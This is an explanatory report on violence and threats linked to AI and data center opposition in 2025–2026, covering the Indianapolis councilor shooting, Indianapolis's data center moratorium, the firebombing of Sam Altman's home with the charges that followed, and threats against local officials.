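Because IMPD leads the case, any charges would most likely come under Indiana law, although federal prosecutors could become involved. The charge that fits best is criminal recklessness under Indiana Code 35-42-2-2, which covers acts that create a substantial risk of bodily injury to another person. It is usually a misdemeanor, but it becomes a Level 5 felony if the person commits it by shooting a firearm into an inhabited dwelling. A Level 5 felony carries one to six years in prison, with an advisory sentence of three years, and a fine of up to $10,000. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the shooter meant to hit anyone or why the shooter chose Gibson's house.

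Prosecutors would have to prove more about the shooter's purpose to win a conviction for intimidation. Indiana Code 35-45-2-1 covers threats intended to make people act against their will or fear retaliation for something lawful they have already done. Gibson's speech on April 1 was lawful, and he still had to make a decision about the call-down. Indiana's definition of a threat includes actions as well as words, so a prosecutor could argue that "No Data Centers," which is an opinion on a protest sign, was a threat to shoot again when left beside a door full of bullet holes. Intimidation also becomes a Level 5 felony if the offender draws or uses a deadly weapon while committing it, so the gun could raise the charge whether or not the victim held public office.

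Attempted murder is far more serious, with a sentence of 20 to 40 years, but it requires proof that the shooter specifically intended to kill. Thirteen shots at an occupied house could have killed someone, but the shooter fired at the door in the middle of the night, when the people inside would probably be in bed, and someone left a message for them to read. Those facts fit an attempt to frighten Gibson better than an attempt to kill him, though a prosecutor who knew more about the shooter might disagree.

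Prosecutors can still bring charges despite the lack of an early arrest. Indiana generally allows five years to charge a Level 5 felony, so the deadline in this case would be April 2031, and it sets no time limit for attempted murder.

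## Data center politics in Indianapolis after the shooting

The Metrobloks rezoning reached the council on May 4, four weeks after the shooting. Gibson had not called it down, and the council approved it without a hearing. News reports did not include a tally or Gibson's vote. The council may have approved the rezoning in a single vote with others.

Jesse Brown, a Democrat from District 13, tried to pull the rezoning from the agenda to force a hearing, but only Gibson could make that request. "There's no correct answer that will make everyone happy," Brown said afterward, according to Mirror Indy. He asked why the council would not "err on the side of just calling for a vote."

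Brown had more success that night with a special resolution urging the commission to stop approving data centers until the city had standards for them. It cited "unprecedented interest in the development of hyperscale data centers" and the consequences for the electrical grid, the water system and residents' peace and quiet. The council passed it unanimously, so Gibson either voted for it or did not vote. Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026) explains that the resolution was only a recommendation, although the headline makes it sound like law. Councilors who had just let one data center through risked little by supporting it, because the commission was free to ignore it.

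### New rules, but no moratorium

City planners published their own draft standards in April, and the commission twice postponed a vote on them, according to Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026). The draft created a special zoning district for data centers, SU-47. Every new data center would need a rezoning into that district, with a public hearing. This would have closed the route Sabey used in March to avoid the council.

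The May draft required at least 200 feet between a data center's main building and any "protected district," which covers residential land, schools and churches. By July the minimum was 400 feet. According to Indy Politics (2026), developers would also have to hide their equipment behind walls, berms and evergreens, file plans for noise, water, electricity and eventual demolition, and maintain a public dashboard of monthly power and water use. Reports of the noise limit differ. Axios in May and WFYI in August put it at 65 decibels at the property line, while WIBC's *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward* (2026) put it at 55.

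The 400-foot separation in these rules would probably have kept Metrobloks from putting buildings on a large part of its 14-acre site, because houses stand directly across North Sherman Drive.

Critics still thought the draft was too weak. Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition argued that it mainly suited the data center companies and left neighbors to put up with the noise, the water use and higher energy costs. Opponents packed the commission's meeting on July 1, and many asked for a moratorium. The commissioners refused and voted 5 to 3 to send the zoning district to the council. People in the crowd shouted expletives at them as they left the room, WIBC reported, citing the Indianapolis Business Journal.

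### How the council turned the rules into a moratorium

Mirror Indy had reported in an article on the draft rules that a moratorium still looked unlikely. Brown and another Democrat, Crista Wells, had pushed the idea for months without winning a majority. Vop Osili, a former council president who is running for mayor in 2027, wanted regulation instead. "We are not a city that will be banning something like infrastructure," he said earlier in the year. Osili was one of the six councilors who had asked Metrobloks in February to pause or withdraw its petition.

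On July 10, nine days after the commission's refusal, Council President Maggie Lewis announced that the council would pursue a moratorium. She did not need a new ordinance, and instead amended the commission's proposal to bar new data center approvals through December 31, 2027. Once the commission certifies a zoning proposal, the council has 90 days to adopt, reject or amend it, and needs three-fifths of its members, or 15 votes, to do so.

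The council's Metropolitan and Economic Development Committee took up her amendment on July 13. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that more than two dozen residents testified and all but one supported a moratorium. One asked why the city wanted a $100 tax increase from residents while giving "these companies massive tax abatements," according to WRTV. Another, Martin DeAgostino, said the council must insist that Mayor Joe Hogsett take a position. About 15 minutes later, Hogsett announced on social media that he supported the moratorium. He had stayed out of the Metrobloks case, but his support now mattered because any amended proposal would have to go back to the nine commissioners, five of whom he appoints.

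The committee voted 10 to 3 for the moratorium, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against. The Republicans objected that Lewis had not defined a data center. On August 10, the full council added a definition covering any facility used primarily to store, manage, process and transmit digital data, with examples including server farms, cloud computing, email and AI. Councilors then passed the moratorium 23 to 1.

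Michael-Paul Hart, the Republican who had called down the Google rezoning in 2025, cast the only vote against. He wanted development standards, which the city could tighten for each project by negotiating commitments from the developer. The final ordinance did drop the SU-47 standards, and it reserved their place in the city code for rules that a committee of experts and residents would help write. *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Hart also expected developers to spend the pause preparing plans for when it ended.

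Coverage of the August 10 vote did not include how Gibson voted. Of the 25 councilors, 24 took part and only Hart was opposed, so Gibson either voted for the moratorium or did not vote. He could have supported it without contradicting himself, because the moratorium did not apply to the Metrobloks project, which he had always argued was different from larger data centers.

Brown also wanted the council to consider removing members of the commission, saying some had ignored the communities where they approved data centers. The council voted 17 to 7 against putting this on the agenda, according to WFYI's *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (2026).

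The commission took the final vote on August 19. Its president, John J. Dillon III, told members that they could not amend the council's text and had to vote yes or no. They approved it 6 to 0, and it took effect immediately. The commission had refused a moratorium seven weeks earlier, but this time the mayor, the council and the city's planners all supported one.

Construction unions, technology companies and economic development groups objected to the moratorium. Matt Mindrum, president of the Indy Chamber, a business group, argued that it made the city look less open to business and could drive away billions of dollars in investment. The moratorium ends less than two months after the November 2027 election for mayor and all 25 council seats, so, as Indy Politics pointed out, no sitting councilor would have to vote on lifting or extending it before facing voters. Hart told the commission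 that less experienced councilors would then be negotiating with developers who had only become "a lot smarter on this topic," as Blanchard (2026) reported in Mirror Indy.

### Why the moratorium does not reach Metrobloks

By August the commission had approved three data centers on which construction had not started: Metrobloks, Sabey and DC Blox, a Georgia company's project on the east side. The ordinance bars the "permitting or allowance" of any data center, and Commissioner Brian Murphy asked whether those words might keep the three developers from getting building permits.

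Chris Steinmetz, the commission's attorney, said they would not. Under Indiana Code 36-7-4-1109, the rules in force when a developer files a land use application continue to apply to that application for three years, and a state statute overrides a city ordinance. Metrobloks filed its rezoning petition in October 2025. If the three years began then, its protection would last until October 2028, well after the moratorium ends.

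On August 10, the council had rejected an amendment that specified how the moratorium applied to projects already approved, according to WFYI's *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County* (2026). If Steinmetz was right about state law, clearer wording would have made little difference. The council's main chance to stop Metrobloks had been on May 4.

The residents of Martindale-Brightwood got very little from the moratorium they had helped win, because the new rules will apply only to later data centers, not to the Metrobloks project. The rules are to cover low-frequency noise, generator testing and soil tests on brownfields, all of which residents had raised in opposing that project.

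### DC Blox and the vote on tax breaks

DC Blox plans a $2 billion project with two buildings on the site of a former Ford plant near the Irvington neighborhood. The land was zoned for other uses, and the company asked for a use variance, so the decision never went to the council.

The commission was due to decide on DC Blox's variance on July 15, two days after the committee vote for a moratorium. On July 14 Brown published a letter demanding that the commissioners impose a moratorium immediately. He warned that developers would rush to file applications before the council could act in August. Megan Vukusich, who directs the Department of Metropolitan Development, replied that her staff had asked Brown for legal citations to support his letter, and she outlined the schedule for the proposal already before the council. The commissioners could have stopped DC Blox without a moratorium by rejecting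 the variance, but they approved it 6 to 1 and did not take up a moratorium.

The two councilors whose districts include parts of the site disagreed. Andy Nielsen was disappointed by the vote. Hart supported the project, although he had led the council's resistance to Google the year before.

DC Blox still wanted tax abatements, and the council did have a vote on those. The package was worth an estimated $113 million, of which $20.5 million would have gone to DC Blox for its buildings and equipment and $92.5 million to its future tenants. In return, the company would have put about $28.5 million into a community plan. In November, a council committee recommended that the full council reject the package.

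On December 2, five days before the full council was expected to vote, DC Blox withdrew the request. "I recognize there's no path forward on votes," Hart told Fenwick (*DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*, 2026). The company, which still has its variance, said it would continue "working with the community," but did not say whether it would build without the abatements or ask for different ones.

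City officials approved about $240 million in tax breaks for Sabey's Decatur Township project, Mirror Indy reported, and the company expects to start construction in 2027.

| Project | Commission's decision | Council's role in the land use decision | Local tax breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabey, Decatur Township | Variances, March 18 | None | About $240 million, approved |
| Metrobloks, Martindale-Brightwood | Rezoning, April 1 | Approved May 4 without a hearing | Nearly $56 million, plus up to $339 million for a tenant; no decision reported |
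| DC Blox, near Irvington | Use variance, July 15 | None | $113 million including tenants, withdrawn December 2 |

### Metrobloks since April

On May 1, before the council voted, five people who live or own homes near 25th Street and Sherman Drive joined the Hoosier Environmental Council in asking for judicial review of the commission's approval of the rezoning, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Martindale-Brightwood residents cite environmental concerns in suit against data center plan*. They argue that the commission erred and that the data center threatens progress in cleaning up the neighborhood. They also cite environmental racism, according to WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood residents take data center fight to court, citing environmental racism* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed by early December. The mayor's office now declines to discuss the project while the case is pending.

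Metrobloks' tax abatements are also unsettled. Indy Economic Development, the nonprofit that Hogsett created and chairs, recommended a package worth nearly $56 million. One abatement would save the company $13.5 million in property tax on the site over 10 years, and another would save it $42 million on equipment over 15 years. Mirror Indy reported that a tenant could save up to $339 million more on its own equipment.

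Metrobloks's deal is worse for the neighborhood than the one DC Blox offered. DC Blox would have paid more into its community plan than it saved on taxes. Metrobloks would save nearly $56 million in taxes, and the most it has proposed giving the neighborhood is $20 million, little more than a third of that.

Vukusich, a member of Hogsett's cabinet, opposed the package that Hogsett's development group, the IEDI, had recommended. "I am urging the IEDI to withdraw their request today," she told the commission on July 15, according to Mirror Indy. She asked the commissioners not to move the tax break forward if the group refused. The hearing was then postponed to August 5, to August 19 and to September 16. A city official had asked for the first two weeks' delay to finalize an outline of the company's commitments, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. No decision on the abatements appears to have been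 announced by early December.

Gibson told WRTV in May that the data center was a "done deal" and that he was taking part in the abatement negotiations. The zoning is settled unless a court overturns it. But Indy Economic Development, which is recommending a tax break for the project, has said that the project "would not be economically feasible" without local incentives. The group has an incentive to say this, and Metrobloks might build without the tax break. If the group is right, though, officials could still stop the project by refusing the abatements.

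Indy Politics (2026) noted that construction had not begun on any of the three approved projects as of the commission's August 19 meeting. Some reports that month said that Metrobloks "is building" its data center, but no clear report of work starting on Sherman Drive has appeared since the meeting.

### The churches and the 2027 election

After the council's vote, the Black Church Coalition, a group of local clergy, focused on the tax breaks. On May 28 its members gathered outside Galilee Missionary Baptist Church to demand that the city give Metrobloks no incentives. They said they had asked Hogsett at least three times for a meeting, but he had declined and referred them to others in his administration (Mirror Indy, 2026). The mayor had congratulated Galilee on its centenary that year, and its pastor, Fitzhugh Lyons Jr., asked how Hogsett could recognize a century of service but be unwilling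 to meet the people who had given it.

The clergy were open to building on the old drive-in site, but they wanted something that would bring jobs or fresh food to a neighborhood with few grocery stores. Lyons doubted that even $20 million would go far. Pastor Regan Robinson also made a political threat, telling Mayor Hogsett that refusing to see the clergy "will eliminate your access to our congregations come campaign season," according to WRTV's *Black Church Coalition demands halt to incentives for data centers*. Hogsett was then considering another run in 2027.

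Organizers with the coalition had similarly warned Gibson in April that he and other councilors who seemed to be going against their constituents on data centers could expect a fight at election time. By early December, data centers were fueling campaigns against sitting councilors, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

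A challenger could realistically beat Gibson in his district. He won the 2023 primary, his only contested race that year, by 365 votes, so he would have lost if 183 of his voters had chosen his opponent. A few active congregations could supply that many votes. But the people angry about the data center would have to unite behind one challenger, and some voters may care more about other issues or sympathize with Gibson because someone shot at his home.

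### Did the shooting change any decision?

The person who left the note wanted no data centers, but the council approved one in Gibson's district four weeks later. Gibson had said before the shooting that he would not call the rezoning down, and he kept to that. Metrobloks did not give way either. Every official decision that spring on the project most closely connected to the attack went the way it had been heading before April 6.

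The moratorium is a harder case because it gave opponents of data centers part of what they wanted, but in the coverage of these votes, no official gave the shooting as a reason. Lewis said she wanted time for more conversations, especially with people who "felt like they haven't been heard," and for a study of the effects on utilities and water. Hogsett called data centers an incredibly important issue for residents. Brown's resolution in May was about the grid, water and noise, and in July he said the moratorium should have come sooner, referring to the fight over Google in 2025.

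Their silence does not prove that the shooting had no influence. A politician frightened into supporting a moratorium would be unlikely to admit it, and one who had only come to take the anger more seriously might not want to appear to reward a gunman. But the timing also suggests that the shooting was not the cause. *Indianapolis City-County Council updates* (Rauworth) reports that the council was already discussing data center policy in early February, and six councilors asked Metrobloks that month to wait for clear rules. Even after the shooting, the commission refused a moratorium on July 1. Lewis announced hers nine days later, after a meeting full of furious residents. *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Cruz, 2026) links her decision to growing opposition from residents.

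By August, at least 17 Indiana counties had adopted temporary moratoriums on data centers, and two more had banned them outright. Indianapolis would probably have adopted its moratorium without the shooting, though perhaps not in the same month or with the same majority.

There is little sign that the attack helped the data center by discrediting its opponents or by making councilors reluctant to oppose Gibson so soon afterward. Brown's attempt to force a hearing failed because he represented the wrong district, and opponents of data centers won more votes as the year went on. The only change officials made in direct response to the shooting was to add security at council meetings.

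## The attacks on Sam Altman's home, April 10 and 12

Four days after the Indianapolis shooting, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Two days later, someone in a car apparently fired a gun near the property. Several news outlets reported the incidents as a pair of attacks on Altman, and at least one blamed both on opposition to AI.

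There is good evidence of an anti-AI motive only for the firebombing. The suspect, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama, was carrying a document about the dangers of AI in which he allegedly wrote that he had tried to kill Altman. Police also arrested two people over the gunfire but gave no motive and did not say that anyone had aimed at Altman's home.

### The firebomb and the headquarters

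At about 3:37 a.m. on Friday, April 10, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, according to *Criminal Complaint* by FBI agent Villalobos (2026). The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he fled. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and the document. Nobody was injured at either place.

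Cameras recorded both incidents, and Villalobos wrote that the same man appeared to be in both recordings. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty in the state case. In public, his lawyer has mostly disputed how serious the crime was and Moreno-Gama's state of mind, and has not suggested that police arrested the wrong man.

In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleged that Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas "in order to kill" Altman. The office attributed this to the complaint, but in it Villalobos alleged only that Moreno-Gama made the trip, then described what he wrote about killing Altman. The allegation about why he traveled therefore depends heavily on what he wrote.

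### What he allegedly wrote

The document had three parts. In the first, which carried Moreno-Gama's name, the writer said he had killed or attempted to kill Altman, called on others to commit similar crimes, and listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second was about the danger that AI would cause human extinction. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived, which suggests that the writer finished it before the attack.

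The evidence suggests that Moreno-Gama wrote the document. It had his name on it, police found it on him, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas that same day. Villalobos wrote only that Moreno-Gama had "apparently authored" it.

The evidence from his online accounts is weaker. A Substack newsletter in his name had published posts about the risks of AI, including extinction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post story. When reporters asked about the account on April 13, Matt Cobo, acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, said investigators still had work to do on that material.

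PauseAI, a group that campaigns for halting the development of advanced AI, confirmed that Moreno-Gama had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there. According to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the group said he had no role in it and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous."

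Together, the document and Moreno-Gama's choice of targets are strong evidence that fear of AI motivated the attack. Investigators in Indianapolis have published nothing comparable, because the note there was only three words long and they have not named a suspect. No court has yet tested the evidence against Moreno-Gama, and an affidavit supporting a complaint only has to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

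### The charges

State and federal prosecutors brought separate cases. ABC News (2026) reported that the second attempted murder count in the state case concerns a security guard at Altman's home.

| Court | Charge | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives | He tried to burn property used in interstate business |
| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm | He had a firebomb, which federal law classes as a firearm |
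| State | Attempted murder of Altman | He tried to kill Altman and intended to do so |
| State | Attempted murder of the guard | He tried to kill the guard and intended to do so |
| State | Attempted arson | He tried to set property on fire |
| State | Possession of destructive devices | He illegally had firebombs |

The explosives charge carries five to 20 years in prison and the firearm charge up to 10. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, said the state charges carry 19 years to life. Before she announced the state charges, some reports also listed criminal threats, according to Fox News (2026), but later summaries of the state case do not mention that charge.

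Villalobos explained that the law behind the federal firearm charge defines a firearm to include incendiary devices. The charge is unrelated to the gun that a housekeeper found two days after the attack in a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama, and Villalobos did not mention that gun.

The explosives charge may depend more on OpenAI's headquarters than on Altman's home. The law covers property used in interstate commerce, and in *Jones v. United States* (2000) the Supreme Court held that an owner-occupied house with no commercial use does not qualify. Villalobos noted in the affidavit that OpenAI does business across state lines. Moreno-Gama did not set the headquarters on fire, but the law also covers attempts.

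Neither federal charge is specifically a terrorism offense. US Attorney Craig Missakian said in the written statement that his office would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted him without that condition, which he may have left out when speaking to reporters. The writings Villalobos described were aimed at company leaders and investors, and she reported no demand on the government.

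### Did he intend to kill?

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on April 14. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that prosecutors had overcharged him and that this was "a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She pointed out that nobody had been hurt. She said he had a history of autism and mental illness, and had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college. His parents said he had never been arrested before and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment.

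Jenkins answered that the evidence showed an intent to murder and that she would have brought the same case if the victim had been "any average San Franciscan."

The damage to the house fits Ward's account better, since the firebomb reached only an outside gate and started a small fire. But an attack that does little damage can still be attempted murder. Prosecutors have the document in which he allegedly wrote that he had tried to kill Altman, and the guards' account of his threats at the headquarters about 80 minutes later.

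The count involving the security guard looks harder to prove. In California, prosecutors must prove that a defendant intended to kill each person named in an attempted murder charge, and nothing Villalobos described suggests that Moreno-Gama knew the guard was there. Prosecutors may have unpublished evidence, since Villalobos wrote that she had left out facts she did not need for the complaint.

Ward later said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. If so, that could affect whether he is guilty of attempted murder and what should happen to him. Psychosis would not rule out a connection to AI, because a psychotic person can still choose a target out of fear of AI.

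### The case since April

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) announced that prosecutors would ask to hold Moreno-Gama without bail. At the April 14 hearing, Judge Kenneth Wine said Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public and kept him in custody. Wine also barred him from contacting or going near Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he were released. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in early May.

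In June, San Francisco police were investigating whether the firebombing suspect had help. They wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), which cites records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a friend or relative who knew nothing about an attack could have made it. There appear to be no later reports that police identified her.

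The same records show that Moreno-Gama checked into the hotel on April 6. News of the Indianapolis shooting came out only that afternoon, so it is unlikely to have prompted his trip to San Francisco. He spent the night of April 8 in Redding, in northern California, and returned to the hotel the next day. Police have not explained why he went to Redding.

Maxwell also reported that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking mental health diversion, under which a California judge can pause a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment and later dismiss the charges. On July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama, who was receiving treatment, had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, but Ward told reporters that the defense was not pursuing it for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

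Competence to stand trial depends on whether a defendant can understand the proceedings and help his lawyers, so a qualifying diagnosis does not mean that he is unfit for trial. No court appears to have ruled on competence in this case.

The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, after Moreno-Gama agreed to more time. At that hearing, a judge decides whether prosecutors have enough evidence to take the case to trial. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of the hearing's result, a trial date, or a plea to the federal charges. The July hearing is the last confirmed stage of the case, although the courts may have acted since without news coverage.

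### The gunfire on April 12

San Francisco police published far less about the second incident. At 2:56 a.m. on Sunday, April 12, officers went to Russian Hill, Altman's neighborhood, to investigate "possible shots fired," according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). They learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence around the time of the possible shooting. Detectives traced the car to its 25-year-old owner, arrested the owner and a 23-year-old at a home on Taylor Street, and seized three firearms there.

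The department did not name Altman, identify the residence or suggest a motive. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reported the link to Altman, citing a police report. According to the Standard's account, as relayed by Fox News, a Honda sedan stopped near his property at about 1:40 a.m. and someone fired a shot from the passenger window. Security staff heard a gunshot, and a camera recorded the license plate as the car drove off.

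Officers booked both people for negligent discharge of a firearm, which California Penal Code section 246.3 defines as deliberately firing a gun in a grossly negligent way that could injure or kill someone. Maliciously shooting at an inhabited house is a more serious offense under section 246. Police could have booked them for that offense if they had probable cause to believe the two had fired at Altman's home. Booking them for the lesser offense suggests that police did not have that evidence when they made the arrests, though the investigation was still open.

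On April 13, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the shooting was unrelated to Altman and that there was no indication anyone was targeting his home. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, described "a shooting near his property that the company said was unrelated." This paraphrase leaves open whether the company meant unrelated to Altman or to the firebombing. The statement to Fox News is clearer, although the company did not say how it knew.

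The shooter may have chosen the house deliberately. The car had driven past once before it stopped, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting*, which cited the Standard. The firebombing two days earlier had also drawn attention to the address. But the property stretches from Chestnut Street to Lombard Street, so people in a car could stop beside it without having chosen it. No published evidence shows what the two people thought about AI, or whether they knew whose house it was.

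Fox News and Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* both wrote that the two suspects had been "charged," but police had said only that they were booked. Booking records the offense for which police arrested someone, and prosecutors then decide whether to file charges. No charging decision or official conclusion about motive appears to have been reported by early December.

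### How the gunfire became a second attack

The claim of two attacks on Altman's home spread within a day of the arrests. Reporters combined the location reported by the Standard with the police announcement, and some attributed to police conclusions that the department had not published. The ABC News report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) cited police for the claim that gunfire had hit the home, but the department's announcement mentioned only possible shots and a car passing a residence. Shapiro added that it was unclear whether the suspects had deliberately targeted Altman's home, but the headline omitted this.

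The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) also alleged in its headline and first sentence that the suspects had targeted the home, but reported further down that police had given no motive and had not mentioned Altman. The Decoder wrote that the home "has been attacked again," though it was more cautious about whether anyone had fired. Engadget wrote that the house "may have been the target of a second attack," which was closer to what reporters knew.

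The telecommunications news site Broadband Breakfast published the boldest version in *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026). The article began by saying that criticism of AI had "turned violent" in San Francisco after two attacks in four days. Neither police nor prosecutors had suggested that motive for the gunfire. As late as Monday morning, Fox News reported that police had not released a possible motive for the firebombing either. Prosecutors filed the federal complaint, which described the document, later that day.

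Not every outlet made this mistake. The Next Web (2026) referred to "attacks" in its summary but called the gunfire a "security incident" in the article. The Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer on April 14 discussed the firebombing and the Indianapolis shooting but left out the gunfire. By then, though, even people with no interest in exaggerating the violence were speaking of more than one attack. In the same story, Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, condemned "the attacks on Sam Altman's home."

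## Other threats and violence over AI and data centers

Journalists linked other incidents in 2025 and 2026 to AI or data centers, but few were as serious as the Indianapolis shooting or the San Francisco firebombing. Most were threats, and police often had no suspect. There appears to be no public count of these incidents, so anyone judging how common they are has to combine individual cases with general research on threats against officials.

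### The threat against OpenAI in November 2025

Five months before the firebombing, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of another activist. On November 21, 2025, OpenAI warned employees in an internal alert that a man linked to the protest group Stop AI had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees," according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, citing Wired. He may also have tried to acquire weapons. Futurism identified him as Sam Kirchner, 27, who had helped start Stop AI the year before and had allegedly threatened to shoot and kill OpenAI employees.

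Kirchner was at first committed to nonviolent protest but grew frustrated that the group was achieving too little, too slowly. He split from it after allegedly assaulting its current leader. He then missed a court hearing, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. About two weeks after the lockdown, he was still missing, and San Francisco police feared he could target OpenAI's staff.

He had said that OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth," and that this justified almost anything he did, so there is good evidence of why he opposed the company. The evidence that he planned an attack is weaker because it comes mostly from other people's accounts. His fear of extinction resembles what Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote before the firebombing and has little in common with residents' complaints about a data center near their homes.

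### Arrests over data center threats

In early 2026, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a resident who had allegedly threatened to shoot people involved in a proposed data center. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026) dates the arrest to January and identifies the targets as city officials or contractors, while Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* dates it to February and identifies the targets as a developer's employees.

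In a better documented case, sheriff's deputies in Imperial County, California, arrested a 22-year-old man on April 17, eleven days after the Indianapolis shooting. He had allegedly threatened a local data center developer in a Facebook group. The district attorney expected to charge him with making criminal threats, a felony, and with misdemeanor online harassment, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). The county held him on $20,000 bail. It did not publish the threats or name the developer, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how serious the threats were.

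The county was already divided over a plan to build a 950,000-square-foot data center next to a residential neighborhood. Peggy Price, who chairs the county board, had complained about posts such as "Price and Kelley are not going to survive this." She acknowledged that some of the posts were ambiguous and that one could be a prediction about an election. A spokesperson for the developer also used extreme language, calling the residents who opposed the project a "Satanic Cult."

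In May, police in Dixon, Illinois, arrested a data center critic whom they accused of threatening Tom Demmer, a former state representative. Demmer heads a business association that was trying to attract a data center operator, according to *Data Center Critic's Arrest Draws Attention to 387-Acre Site* (2026).

These arrests were for alleged threats of violence, but most arrests in data center disputes were not. Tom's Hardware (2026) relayed a count of 37 people arrested during the year while protesting data centers. The count does not measure violence, because most of those arrested had acted peacefully, including an Oklahoma farmer who spoke a few seconds past a meeting's time limit.

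### Threats against local officials

Officials in several small communities have reported threats, but no arrests have been announced. The cases below come from Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, Raw Story's *Red state official faces threats over project* and Gizmodo.

| Place | What officials had decided | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
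| Saline Township, Michigan | Rejected a rezoning, then settled the developer's lawsuit and let the project proceed | Treasurer Jennifer Zink announced her resignation in May 2026, citing death threats |
| Box Elder County, Utah | Approved a 9-gigawatt data center | Commissioner Lee Perry said he and his family had received threats, and police stood guard outside his home |
| Salix, Iowa | Annexed 900 acres of farmland for a site Google was evaluating | The mayor described online threats against the whole city government, which the sheriff's office was investigating |
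| Marshall, Michigan | Passed a one-year moratorium on August 3, 2026 | Police warned council members of a credible death threat |

The Marshall case differs from the usual one, in which opponents threaten officials who support a data center. The council had passed a moratorium, as opponents wanted, nine days before police contacted the mayor. The threat could have come from a supporter angry about the moratorium or an opponent who thought it too weak. Police had identified no suspect by late August, and nobody had established which side the sender was on. NBC News reported that month that officials were receiving death threats whichever way they voted.

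The Salix council postponed a vote on its own moratorium after threatening posts put the town's government "in the crosshairs." On August 20, it rejected the moratorium 3 to 2, with police officers in the room.

Some of what officials describe is abuse rather than a threat. Zink told a township meeting that people had said they would "tar and feather" her, which is a threat if they meant it. She also cited someone's wish that board members die of Lyme disease, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a reprint of a Newsweek story. Such a wish can frighten an official into resigning even if the person who expressed it doesn't plan to hurt anyone.

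For some incidents, the only evidence is the official's own account. Amy Drake, a county council member in northern Indiana, said someone "swatted" her family while she was at a data center meeting in December 2025. Swatting means making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. The timing suggests a connection to the meeting but doesn't prove one.

### Plots and attacks on buildings

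The alleged plot that could have killed the most people was only partly connected to data centers. Authorities arrested five people over a plan to attack a mixed martial arts event on the White House lawn on June 14, 2026, and charged them with conspiracy to commit murder. They said the group intended to explode drones over the crowd and shoot people as they fled. The mother of a 19-year-old suspect had called police four days earlier. According to prosecutors, she said her son had joined an online group whose grievances included government corruption, the Jeffrey Epstein files and "data centers taking up all the water in communities."

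Data centers were one of several grievances behind the plot, and the alleged targets were the crowd and senior government officials, not a data center, an AI company or a local councilor. Newsweek gave data centers too much weight when it presented the plot as the latest sign that anger over AI infrastructure was turning violent.

The most recent threat came on November 18, 2026, when someone found a note threatening a shooting at a QTS data center in Fayetteville, Georgia. Managers evacuated part of the campus while police investigated, and police determined that the site was secure, according to WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026). The headline suggests a phone call, but the article describes a note found on the campus. No motive has been published, so whoever wrote the note could as easily have been an angry employee or a hoaxer as an opponent of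 data centers.

In July 2026, members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons containing hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). They objected to the data center's electricity use and to the power of a small group of very rich people.

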